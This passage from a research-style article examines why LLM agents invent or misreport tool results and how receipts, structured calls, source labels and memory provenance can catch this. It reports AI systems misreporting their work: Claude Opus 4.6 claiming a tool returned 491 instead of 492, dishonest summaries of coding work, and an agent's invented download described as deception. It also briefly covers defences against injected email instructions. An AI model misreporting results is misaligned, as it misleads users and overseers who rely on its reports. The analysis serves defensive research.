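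Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is the main factor, because the two kinds of training were otherwise the same. But the model that reasoned also learned far more about using tools, as its reward shows. It may have made more errors simply because it had learned more thoroughly that calling a tool earns reward.

Two other results support their explanation better. Errors also rose when they trained the model only on school mathematics, which involves no tools. Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing the network, made more errors with reasoning on. With an irrelevant tool, the 8-billion-parameter version's error rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%. With no tool, it rose only from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of about four requests out of 296.

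The proposed cause is that training rewards confident chains of reasoning, which teaches the model to fill gaps with plausible content. To look for signs of this, Yin and colleagues also compared the model's hidden states before and after the mathematics training. The states hardly changed for mathematics problems (a similarity above 0.9, where 1 means identical), but they drifted further for requests involving tools, to below 0.75 in some layers. The training therefore affected more than mathematics, but this doesn't show that the drift causes the errors, and Yin and colleagues say they don't have a complete causal account. They tested only open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

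More capable models are not necessarily worse. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its programming work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Summarizing programming work is different from reporting tool results, but both require an agent to report accurately what happened.

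### What each remedy can catch

Developers can prevent some of these errors and detect others afterwards. The right-hand column covers signed receipts and ordinary logs.

| Error | Stop sequence | Structured calls | Check against a list of tools | Check against receipts or logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The model writes the tool's result itself** | Usually | Usually | No | Yes, if the check links the claim to a tool |
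| **The model calls a tool that doesn't exist** | No | Usually | Yes | Only if it reports a result |
| **The model misreports a real result** | No | No | No | Often |
| **The tool looks up the wrong city** | No | No | No | Only if the check also compares the request with the question |

A stop sequence is text that makes the software end generation when the model writes it. Hugging Face's repaired agent uses "Observation:". But a model that goes straight from its tool request to a final answer never writes "Observation:", so the software doesn't stop it before the answer. Gurram suggests stopping generation right after the request, or rejecting any final answer that follows a request the harness hasn't run.

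Structured calls restrict what the model can write as a request. In *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, Iyer (2026) compared an interface that enforces each tool's format with one in which the model writes its request as ordinary text. Ten models made 3 calls to invented tools with the enforced format, all from small open models, and 34 with ordinary text. With ordinary text, every model made faulty calls of some kind, in 13% to 57% of cases. Size didn't help, since a 675-billion-parameter model did about as badly as much smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, and its faulty calls contained values of the wrong type rather than invented tools. Iyer wrote the prompts to provoke such errors, so the rates in everyday use should be much lower.

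The harness can also compare each request with its list of registered tools before running anything. Iyer's version checks the tool's name, then that the request has the right fields, then that each value has the right type. It rejected all 322 faulty calls in the experiment, but this was guaranteed because the same list determined which calls counted as faulty. The check can't reject a valid request for the wrong tool, or catch a result that the model invents without making a request. It is also harder to do when an agent combines tools from several providers, because two tools may have the same name. In that setting, even some leading models that had made no such errors with a single list made them.

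An instruction can help too, depending on what it asks for. Telling Yin and colleagues' trained model not to use tools it hadn't been given reduced its error rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Training it to prefer honest answers reduced the rate to 55.8%, but its reward on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. Sethi and colleagues examined nine agent frameworks and found that none included instructions for what to do when a tool fails. In their benchmark, a short instruction to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering worked much better, reducing dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.87%. An instruction merely to verify the result reduced them to 6.5%. They argue that the status line works because it gives the model something to write other than an answer. But every tool in the benchmark failed, so the experiment couldn't test whether the instruction also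 makes models report failures that didn't happen.

### Receipts for tools that ran

A receipt records that the harness really ran a tool. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system that works as follows:

1. The harness runs the tool and records its name, the time, and fingerprints of the request and the result. It also extracts facts that are easy to check, such as "3 emails, from Alice".
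2. It signs the record with a secret key that the model never sees.
3. The model receives the result and the receipt's number, and writes its answer. It also labels each claim as a direct result, an inference, a statement from an outside source, a report that nothing was found, or unsupported.
4. A program looks up the receipt for each claim and compares the facts.

If the model claims to have searched the user's email but no receipt exists, the program can flag the claim without knowing what the emails contain. A plain log that the model can't edit would also show that no search took place, so this check doesn't need a signature. A signature is useful when someone might alter the record later. But in the format Basu gives, the signature covers the fingerprint of the result but not the extracted facts, so a careful checker should extract the facts again from the result itself.

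Basu tested the system on 1,800 invented scenarios, two thirds of which contained an inserted error. It detected 94.2% of references to tools that never ran, 89.1% of wrong facts and 87.6% of wrong counts, and raised a false alarm in 4% of the correct scenarios. It detected 82.3% of inferences that the model had presented as direct results. These are harder to detect because the system relies partly on the model's own labels, so it may miss a guess that the model has labeled as a direct result. Real errors may also be subtler than inserted ones.

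Even a perfect receipt proves only what the tool returned. The invented download would pass because the agent did open the file, and a temperature from a broken thermometer would pass too.

Checking values against a log can block correct answers and miss wrong ones. One rule in Gurram's monitor withheld any answer containing a number that appeared in no tool result. With GPT-4o mini, it withheld 62 answers, of which only 24% were wrong, compared with 56% of all answers. This was partly because the rule counted list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported values. It also couldn't detect an invented result when no tool had run, because there was no observation to compare with the answer. And if the harness had looked up Manchester instead of London, the answer would pass because Manchester's temperature would be in the log.

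The validator avoids these mistakes because it has a record of the request the agent should have made and the result the simulated tool should have returned. It also accepts averages and converted units. No such record exists when an agent is in real use, but software could at least check that the city in the request matches the city in the question.

### Is "confabulation" the right word?

People describe the same behaviour in different terms. therealjhuber, in *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*, attributes a night of fabrications by Claude to "confabulation under uncertainty", while *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* describes an agent's invented download as deception. Confabulating patients believe what they report and deceivers don't, but a model that writes an observation no tool produced may fit neither description. It may just be predicting what comes next in such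 a document, without representing the result as something it has received.

That defence no longer holds once the model reads its own text. In a harness that inserts real results into the assistant's turn, an invented "Observation" with a weight for toy poodles consists of the same tokens as a real one, so the model continues exactly as it would have if the tool had returned that weight. The invention may begin as a prediction, but the model uses it as an observation in the final answer, which is quite close to what happens in a patient. A separate role tag for tool results would at least give the model a way to tell real results from invented ones.

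Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published with the model in February 2026, describes a case in which a tool returned 492 as the answer to a mathematics problem, but the model claimed that the tool had returned 491, the correct answer. The researchers traced the internal patterns that led to this number. They found that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this earlier result outweighed the tool's 492. They found no sign that the model had planned to mislead anyone.

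But after the model wrote "491", internal patterns associated with deception and false information became active. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?". So "confabulation" fits how this error arose, but not what followed. The retired psychiatrist remained convinced that she had patients to see, whereas the model apparently represented its report as false and left it uncorrected. This is a detailed analysis of one example, and the interpretation of such internal patterns is uncertain.

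Bernecker's definition of confabulation lets researchers test for it by checking whether a report depends on what happened, without knowing what the model believed. They could change the tool's result from 492 to 500 and run the model again. If the model still reports that the tool returned 491, the number came from the model, even though 491 is the correct answer to the problem.

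## Can a record of sources kept outside the model do the job?

Researchers can test whether a model's report depends on a tool's result by changing the result and running the model again. A working agent can't do this with something it wrote a month ago. It needs a record, made at the time, of where each piece of content came from.

That record has to survive in the agent's long-term memory, a store of notes outside the context that the agent searches when it needs them. Suppose Ana emails the user on Monday 2 March that Wednesday's meeting has moved to Thursday. The agent infers that Ana is travelling on Wednesday, which is plausible but isn't in the email. A month later the user asks whether Ana was in the office on 4 March, and the agent replies, "No, Ana said that she was travelling." This is one way it could happen:

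| Step | In the example | What happens to the source |
|---|---|---|
| **Write** | The agent saves two notes, "meeting moved to Thursday" and "Ana travelling on Wednesday" | The store keeps the text but not which note came from the email |
| **Summarise** | A model condenses the notes to "Ana is travelling on Wednesday, so the meeting is on Thursday" | The observation and the inference now share a sentence |
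| **Merge** | The memory system adds this to an older note, "Ana's travel plans, from her emails" | The inference takes over the older note's source |
| **Retrieve** | A search returns the merged note, and the harness inserts it as a tool result | The role tag marks the agent's own words as outside content |
| **Answer** | "Ana said that she was travelling" | The user has no reason to doubt it |

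Ana may really have been travelling. The reply would still be wrong about the source, like a lucky guess at London's temperature.

### Memory systems that keep the source

Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, compare their own memory system with ten others, some of which keep a link to the source while others lose it. Mem0 replaces an old fact when a new one contradicts it and keeps no history of the change. Memobase deletes the original messages after processing them, so nobody could check whether Ana had mentioned a trip. Mastra's Observational Memory keeps a dated log in the model's context, but a model rewrites the log when it grows too long, which breaks the link to the original conversation. By contrast, Zep keeps links to the episodes its facts came from and marks outdated facts as invalid instead of deleting them. Every entry in ByteRover also carries a record of its source.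 Zhu and Wu are describing competitors to their own system, so their descriptions may not be the most generous.

Agent Zero Memory keeps the raw emails, files and conversations separate from the notes that a model derives from them. Each note has fields for its origin, its creation time and a pointer to the evidence. There are five possible origins, including "DIALOGUE" for conversations and "INFER" for inferences. The note about Ana's trip would have the origin "INFER" and a pointer to her email. A separate part of the memory holds lasting facts about the user, such as preferences. A fixed procedure builds this part from notes the user has curated, so a model's inferences can't enter it.

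Under what Zhu and Wu call a citation lock, the agent may cite only items it has opened when it answers a question, and each claim must have a cited item that supports it. If the agent can't meet these conditions, it must decline to answer. Zhu and Wu conclude that this structurally rules out fabrication.

That conclusion is too strong for the example. The agent could open and cite its own note about the trip, and the note does support the claim that Ana was travelling. The evidence pointer might make the mistake more convincing, because it leads to a real email from Ana. A user who sees her email beside the claim will probably assume that she mentioned the trip. Only the origin "INFER" shows that the agent inferred it, so the answer has to display that origin along with the citation.

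On LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories, the system answered 95.60% correctly, compared with 94.87% for Mastra's. On the 1,540 questions of LoCoMo, a similar benchmark, it reached 93.60%, compared with 92.50% for Mem0. The figures for Mastra and Mem0 come from their own test set-ups, so these small differences mean little. The gap to Mastra is less than four questions out of 500. By Zhu and Wu's account, Mastra's system keeps no sources once it has rewritten its log, so a system can evidently do well on LongMemEval without them. The benchmarks measure whether answers are correct, and Zhu and Wu didn't test their system without the origins and pointers.

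*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on recording what agents do. Some link claims to supporting documents, some log every event in a run, some track where untrusted data goes, and some manage what an agent remembers. The survey combines these approaches in a graph with nine kinds of link. The most useful distinction for the example is between content that influenced a conclusion and content that supports it. Ana's email led the agent to write the note about her trip, but the email doesn't establish that she was travelling. The survey calls a claim that derives from a source but isn't supported by it an "attributable hallucination". A memory with only one kind of link would connect the email to the trip in the same way as to the new meeting day.

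None of the 26 benchmarks and datasets in the survey's catalogue tests the whole chain from source to answer. Few of the systems have any reported protection against someone altering the record afterwards.

### Labels that follow the data

A memory system that attaches sources to its notes could still lose those sources when a model combines two notes into a third. Information-flow control, a technique from computer security, addresses this by labeling each piece of data when it enters the system and passing the label on to every value that depends on it.

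*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent that uses this technique to guard against instructions an attacker has hidden in, say, an email. FIDES labels such an email as untrusted. While the email is in the model's context, a program outside the model blocks risky actions such as sending messages to strangers. CaMeL, another defence, also tracks how untrusted data spreads.

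If a value $y$ depends on the inputs $x_1$ to $x_n$, its label is

$$\lambda(y) = \lambda(x_1) \sqcup \lambda(x_2) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \lambda(x_n).$$

The sign $\sqcup$ means "join", and its effect depends on the labels. If the labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", a single untrusted input makes the result untrusted. If they list who may read a document, only people who may read every input may read the result. If they list sources, the join is the combined list.

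*SPA* (2026) applies the rule to agents that keep data from one request to the next. It also adds to each step the label of whatever led the agent to take it. If the agent cancels Ana's lunch booking because of a note about her trip, the cancellation inherits the note's label, even if its text doesn't mention the trip. A model's output also inherits the labels of its inputs, so an attacker can't make a text trusted by having a model rewrite it.

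But the security version of this rule wouldn't catch the error about Ana. Costa and colleagues treat the model as trusted, so an inference from a trusted email also counts as trusted. To keep self-generated content apart from observed content, the label has to list the sources, including the model. In the next table, the agent trusts Ana's emails, and a second message from her confirms the trip.

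| Item in memory | Security label | Sources, counting the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's first email** | Trusted | Email 1 |
| **Exact copy of the line about Thursday** | Trusted | Email 1 |
| **The agent's note that Ana is travelling** | Trusted | Email 1, model |
| **The agent's summary of both** | Trusted | Email 1, model |
| **Ana's message confirming the trip** | Trusted | Email 2 |
| **A merged note about the trip** | Trusted | Email 1, email 2, model |

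If the model reads an email and then writes a careful summary and a wild guess, both get the same label because both are self-generated. To keep the new meeting day as observed content, the harness has to copy the line from the email rather than let the model rephrase it.

The last row shows a more serious problem. Once Ana has confirmed the trip, the agent has a perfectly good outside source for it, but the merged note still lists the model, because the rule never removes a label. Joining labels makes sense when a conclusion needs all of its inputs. Here, either route would be enough to reach the conclusion:

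$$(\text{email 1 and model}) \;\text{ or }\; \text{email 2}$$

If the memory stored the two routes separately, the agent could cite Ana for the trip based on her second message alone. The memory should also keep the dates. If, before that message, the agent told someone that Ana had mentioned a trip, it was wrong about the source, even though she later confirmed the trip.

Labels also help expose false confirmations. Suppose the agent infers that Ana is away, writes "Ana away" in a shared calendar, and finds the entry a week later. Without a label, the entry looks like independent evidence, and the agent would count its own conclusion twice. If the label has stayed with the entry, it still reads "email 1, model", so the agent can tell that the calendar adds no new evidence. Many calendars have no field for such a label, and for those the harness would have to keep a list of what the agent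 has written to outside services.

### A store that the agent writes to itself

An agent that saves its answers and later retrieves them could either spread an early error or gradually outvote it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, measured which of these happens. Their experiment worked as follows:

1. The store starts with ten records about an invented fact, such as a company's figure of 68.91 million. In the main test, nine of the ten contain the same wrong digit.
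2. The software picks eight records at random and asks a model the question.
3. It adds the model's answer to the store as a new record and never deletes anything.
4. It repeats this 150 times, so the store ends with 160 records.

The stores rarely ended up mixed. Across 44 runs of each of five models, 79% of the stores ended mostly false, and nearly all the others ended mostly true. A small difference could decide the outcome. In two runs of Gemma 3 27B, seven of the first eight retrieved records were false. In one run, the model still wrote the true figure, and the store ended 7% false. In the other, it copied the false figure, and the store ended 99% false.

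A store that starts out mostly true can still become mostly false. With one model, this happened in 10 of 20 runs when only one of the ten original records was false. Using a more capable model did not solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a mostly false store in all 20 of its runs.

The invented figures overstate the danger for familiar facts. With real capital cities, models shown only false records copied the falsehood 71% of the time when they had learned little about the country, and 41% when they had learned the answer well. Notes about Ana's travel plans are closer to the invented figures, because a model has no other information about them.

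The results also depended heavily on how the software chose records. Most real memory systems retrieve the notes most similar to the question, not a random sample. When the researchers did this, stores with one false record ended mostly false in 3% of runs, down from 53% with random sampling, but stores with nine false records ended that way in every run. Similarity search kept returning the same few records, so whichever version was ahead tended to stay ahead.

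Adding true records from outside helped most at the start. The researchers replaced 15 of the model's 150 answers with the truth:

| When the 15 true records arrived | Stores that ended mostly false |
|---|---|
| **At the beginning** | 20% |
| **Spread evenly** | 33% |
| **At the end** | 40% |
| **Never** | 47% |

These percentages come from only 15 runs each. In the larger test, with 220 runs per schedule, the last one rose to 79%, so the exact levels are unreliable, but the order of the three schedules stayed the same. For the agent in the example, this suggests checking the trip with Ana before many other notes depend on it.

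Chen and colleagues also labeled the records by source. The labels changed the outcome only when they happened to correlate with which records were true, and one of the control experiments failed for technical reasons. The result means that a developer can't expect labels alone to rid a store of false records, since an agent's own records aren't necessarily less accurate than those it received. It doesn't show that source labels are useless, because the experiment measured how much of the store was true, not whether the model could report where a record came from.

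### Keeping the evidence and discarding the inference

If inferences cause trouble later, an agent could use them once and then delete them. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested this with three open models on simulated household, shopping and science tasks. Their agent keeps records of what it did and how each task ended. For a new task, it can work out advice from similar records, follow it, and then delete it.

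| What the agent kept | Average success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| **Only its inferred rules** | 49.0% |
| **Records and inferred rules** | 49.3% |
| **Records, used directly** | 53.5% |
| **Records, with temporary advice** | 59.9% |

The temporary-advice agent also chose between several ways of using its records, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of deletion. In a more direct comparison, the agent either saved or discarded the same kind of advice. Discarding it did better in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points.

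In the example, the agent would keep Ana's email and delete its note about the trip. If asked about 4 March, it could reread the email and might draw the same inference, but it could then say that it had just inferred the answer. This works only if the email survives, because an agent with neither the email nor a note loses whatever it could have learned from the email.

Deleting a rule doesn't remove its effects. Suppose an agent wrongly decides that it must heat an egg before picking it up, and fails. The record of that attempt remains after the rule is deleted, and the agent may later infer the same wrong rule from it. When the researchers traced rules back to earlier ones, they found that in most of six settings, rules that came from a harmful-looking rule were more likely to look harmful too. They don't claim that the earlier rules were the cause, because difficult tasks could produce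 the same pattern.

Some inferences are also worth keeping. In a separate test on 30 tasks, correct rules raised a model's success from 23% to 40%, while incorrect ones lowered it to 20%. An agent that discards all its inferences has to rediscover the correct rules each time.

### Checking a note before saving it

Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, propose checking a candidate fact before the agent saves it. The model compares the fact with its source and rates from 0 to 1 how well the source supports it. It does this five times, and the agent saves the fact only if the average is at least 0.7. The instructions require explicit support, so "Ana is travelling on Wednesday" should fail when the model compares it with her email.

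On short invented texts, the check worked almost perfectly. Half of the candidate facts were false, but only 1.2% of those that passed were. Real conversations were much harder. The researchers changed one detail in half of the candidate facts, such as the country someone had moved from, and the published rates work out to these counts for Qwen2.5-32B:

| | Correct facts saved | False facts saved | False share of saved facts |
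|---|---|---|---|
| **Long conversations** | 29 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 34.1% |
| **Shorter conversations about personal details** | 38 of 41 | 22 of 41 | 36.7% |

The two percentages are similar, but the check failed in different ways. In the long conversations it threw away 42% of the correct facts, mainly because people had only implied them or had spread them over many turns. In the shorter ones it kept nearly all the correct facts, but also more than half of the false ones. Llama 3.3 70B did better, with false shares of 19.0% and 32.1%.

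In the tests on conversations, the check also looked for support in the agent's own memory, where the researchers had already placed the correct facts. If an agent had stored Ana's trip as a fact, the check would find support there for storing it again. Chen and colleagues tried a simpler check that accepted a new record only if it agreed with the majority of the store. This did no harm when the store started mostly true, but when it started mostly false, the check rejected the model's corrections, and the stores of all five models ended about 99% false. A check for support should therefore compare a note with the original source, not with other notes.

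A model may be a poor judge of its own mistakes. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an agent that tries to pay for a changed reservation with travel certificates, which isn't allowed. When the system rejects the payment, the agent concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order, and saves the advice to reorder them and try again. The paper calls this a self-confirmation trap, because the saved lesson reinforces the original error. It proposes having someone other than the acting agent write the lesson, and saving it only if every reviewer agrees.

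### When everything is "inferred"

If labels are only added and never removed, they will eventually spread to everything. Suppose the agent has the note about Ana's trip in its context while it writes a summary of the office budget. A strict rule gives the summary the note's label too, because the model could have used the note. After a few weeks, nearly every note would list dozens of emails and the model as sources, and the labels would no longer help anyone find out where a claim came from.

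Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated this spread, which they call label creep, in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). They modelled teams of agents that remember every label they encounter. The simulation used no language models, only tasks made up of tool calls that depended on each other. Labels spread less when agents could pass results directly to whoever needed them. With four labelled calls out of 20, routing messages through a central coordinator raised the share of affected calls by about 5 percentage points compared with the ideal network. Labels also spread less when there were more agents and when only a few of them had the sensitive tools. But labels spread even in the ideal network, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a rule for removing labels.

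Security has rules for relaxing labels, but they don't carry over well to labels that record sources. FIDES can hide an email from the main model and have a second model without tools extract a single item from it in a fixed format. An attacker can hardly hide an instruction in a "yes" or a date, so it may be safe to relax the security label. But if the second model answers "yes" when asked whether Ana is travelling, that answer is still an inference. The harness should remove the label "model" only if it finds the claim in the source itself.

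Another approach is to estimate how much each source contributed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with graded ones, which would show that the budget summary took almost nothing from the note about Ana. However, a small contribution can still matter. In a long summary of the month, the trip might take up only four words, and the agent would later get those words wrong.

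NeuroTaint, the tracking system in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), looks for influence in the meaning of texts and follows it across sessions. On the paper's own benchmark, it had an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. A score of 1 would mean finding every case of influence with no false alarms. On two older benchmarks, the two systems did about equally well. The cases NeuroTaint missed mostly involved influence through meaning or across sessions. The note about Ana involves both, since the agent reworded the email and used the result a month later.

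### One sentence with three sources

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also points out that someone has to decide how large a piece of text each label should cover. A label for the whole context is too coarse, and even a label for each sentence may be. The agent's summary was "Ana is travelling on Wednesday, so the meeting is on Thursday", which makes three claims:

| Claim | Source when the agent wrote it | Source after Ana confirms the trip |
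|---|---|---|
| **The meeting is on Thursday** | Ana's first email | Ana's first email |
| **Ana is travelling on Wednesday** | The agent's inference | Ana's second message |
| **The meeting moved because of the trip** | The agent's inference | Still the agent's inference |

The word "so" makes a causal claim that is easy to overlook. Ana's confirmation makes the sentence look fully supported, but she may have moved the meeting for another reason, such as an unavailable room. To label the sentence properly, the system has to split it into claims. Usually a model would have to do this, so the split is also self-generated and may omit the claim that needs a label.

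### What the records cost

A complete archive of emails and conversations takes up little space, but a model needs time and money to read it for every question. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Lossy to Verified*, reduce the reading by linking short summaries to an archive that nobody can alter. The agent reads the summaries first and opens the archive only if they don't contain enough to answer the question. On LoCoMo, this used 54.1% fewer input tokens and reduced delay by 60.7% compared with always using the archive, while accuracy fell from 0.873 to 0.851.

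This design works well for details that a summary has left out, such as an allergy, but less well for details that a summary has added. The summary line "Ana is travelling on Wednesday" seems to answer the question about 4 March, so the agent may never open the email that would show the line was an inference. Perhaps the agent should always check the archive when asked what somebody said.

Writing to the record also takes time and computation. Zhang and Li's check takes 264 to 363 milliseconds per fact, or roughly five minutes for a thousand facts. A faster version takes 23 to 28 milliseconds but did worse on the long conversations. Zhu and Wu report that Zep, which uses a model to process each message as it arrives, needed more than 600,000 tokens to take in one LoCoMo conversation. Their own system does this work in the background. With it, answering a LongMemEval question typically took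 6 to 21 seconds and cost 0.2 to 5 cents, depending on the model. For an assistant that handles someone's email, this overhead seems manageable.

### Labels the model ignores and inferences it never writes down

Even a correct label has no effect if only the model reads it and the model ignores it. Models often go by a text's style rather than its role tag, and a mark such as "INFER" inside a retrieved note is just more text. FIDES doesn't rely on the model to follow the labels, because a separate program reads them and blocks disallowed actions.

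A program would find it harder to do the same for an answer, because sending an email is a distinct event, while "Ana said" may appear anywhere in a paragraph. The harness could require every such statement to cite a message from the person named, much as it can require a receipt for a tool call. The model could still write "Ana was travelling that day", which names no source, and the user might assume it came from Ana.

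The agent never writes some of its inferences to the store. It might conclude that Ana is travelling, not record that, and leave her off the guest list for a dinner on Wednesday. A log would show that the agent read the email and later wrote the list, but not that it inferred Ana was travelling. Similarly, researchers had to look inside Claude Opus 4.6 to find out why it had reported 491 as its tool's result.

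The harness can still identify such content by elimination. Everything that reaches the agent from outside passes through the harness, so it can keep a complete copy and treat whatever isn't in the copy as the model's own. It would then label the guest list "model", even though nobody recorded the inference behind it. This works well for names, numbers and exact quotations, which a program can search for. If the agent has paraphrased an email, a person or a model has to judge whether the email supports the new wording, and a model's judgement would also be self-generated.
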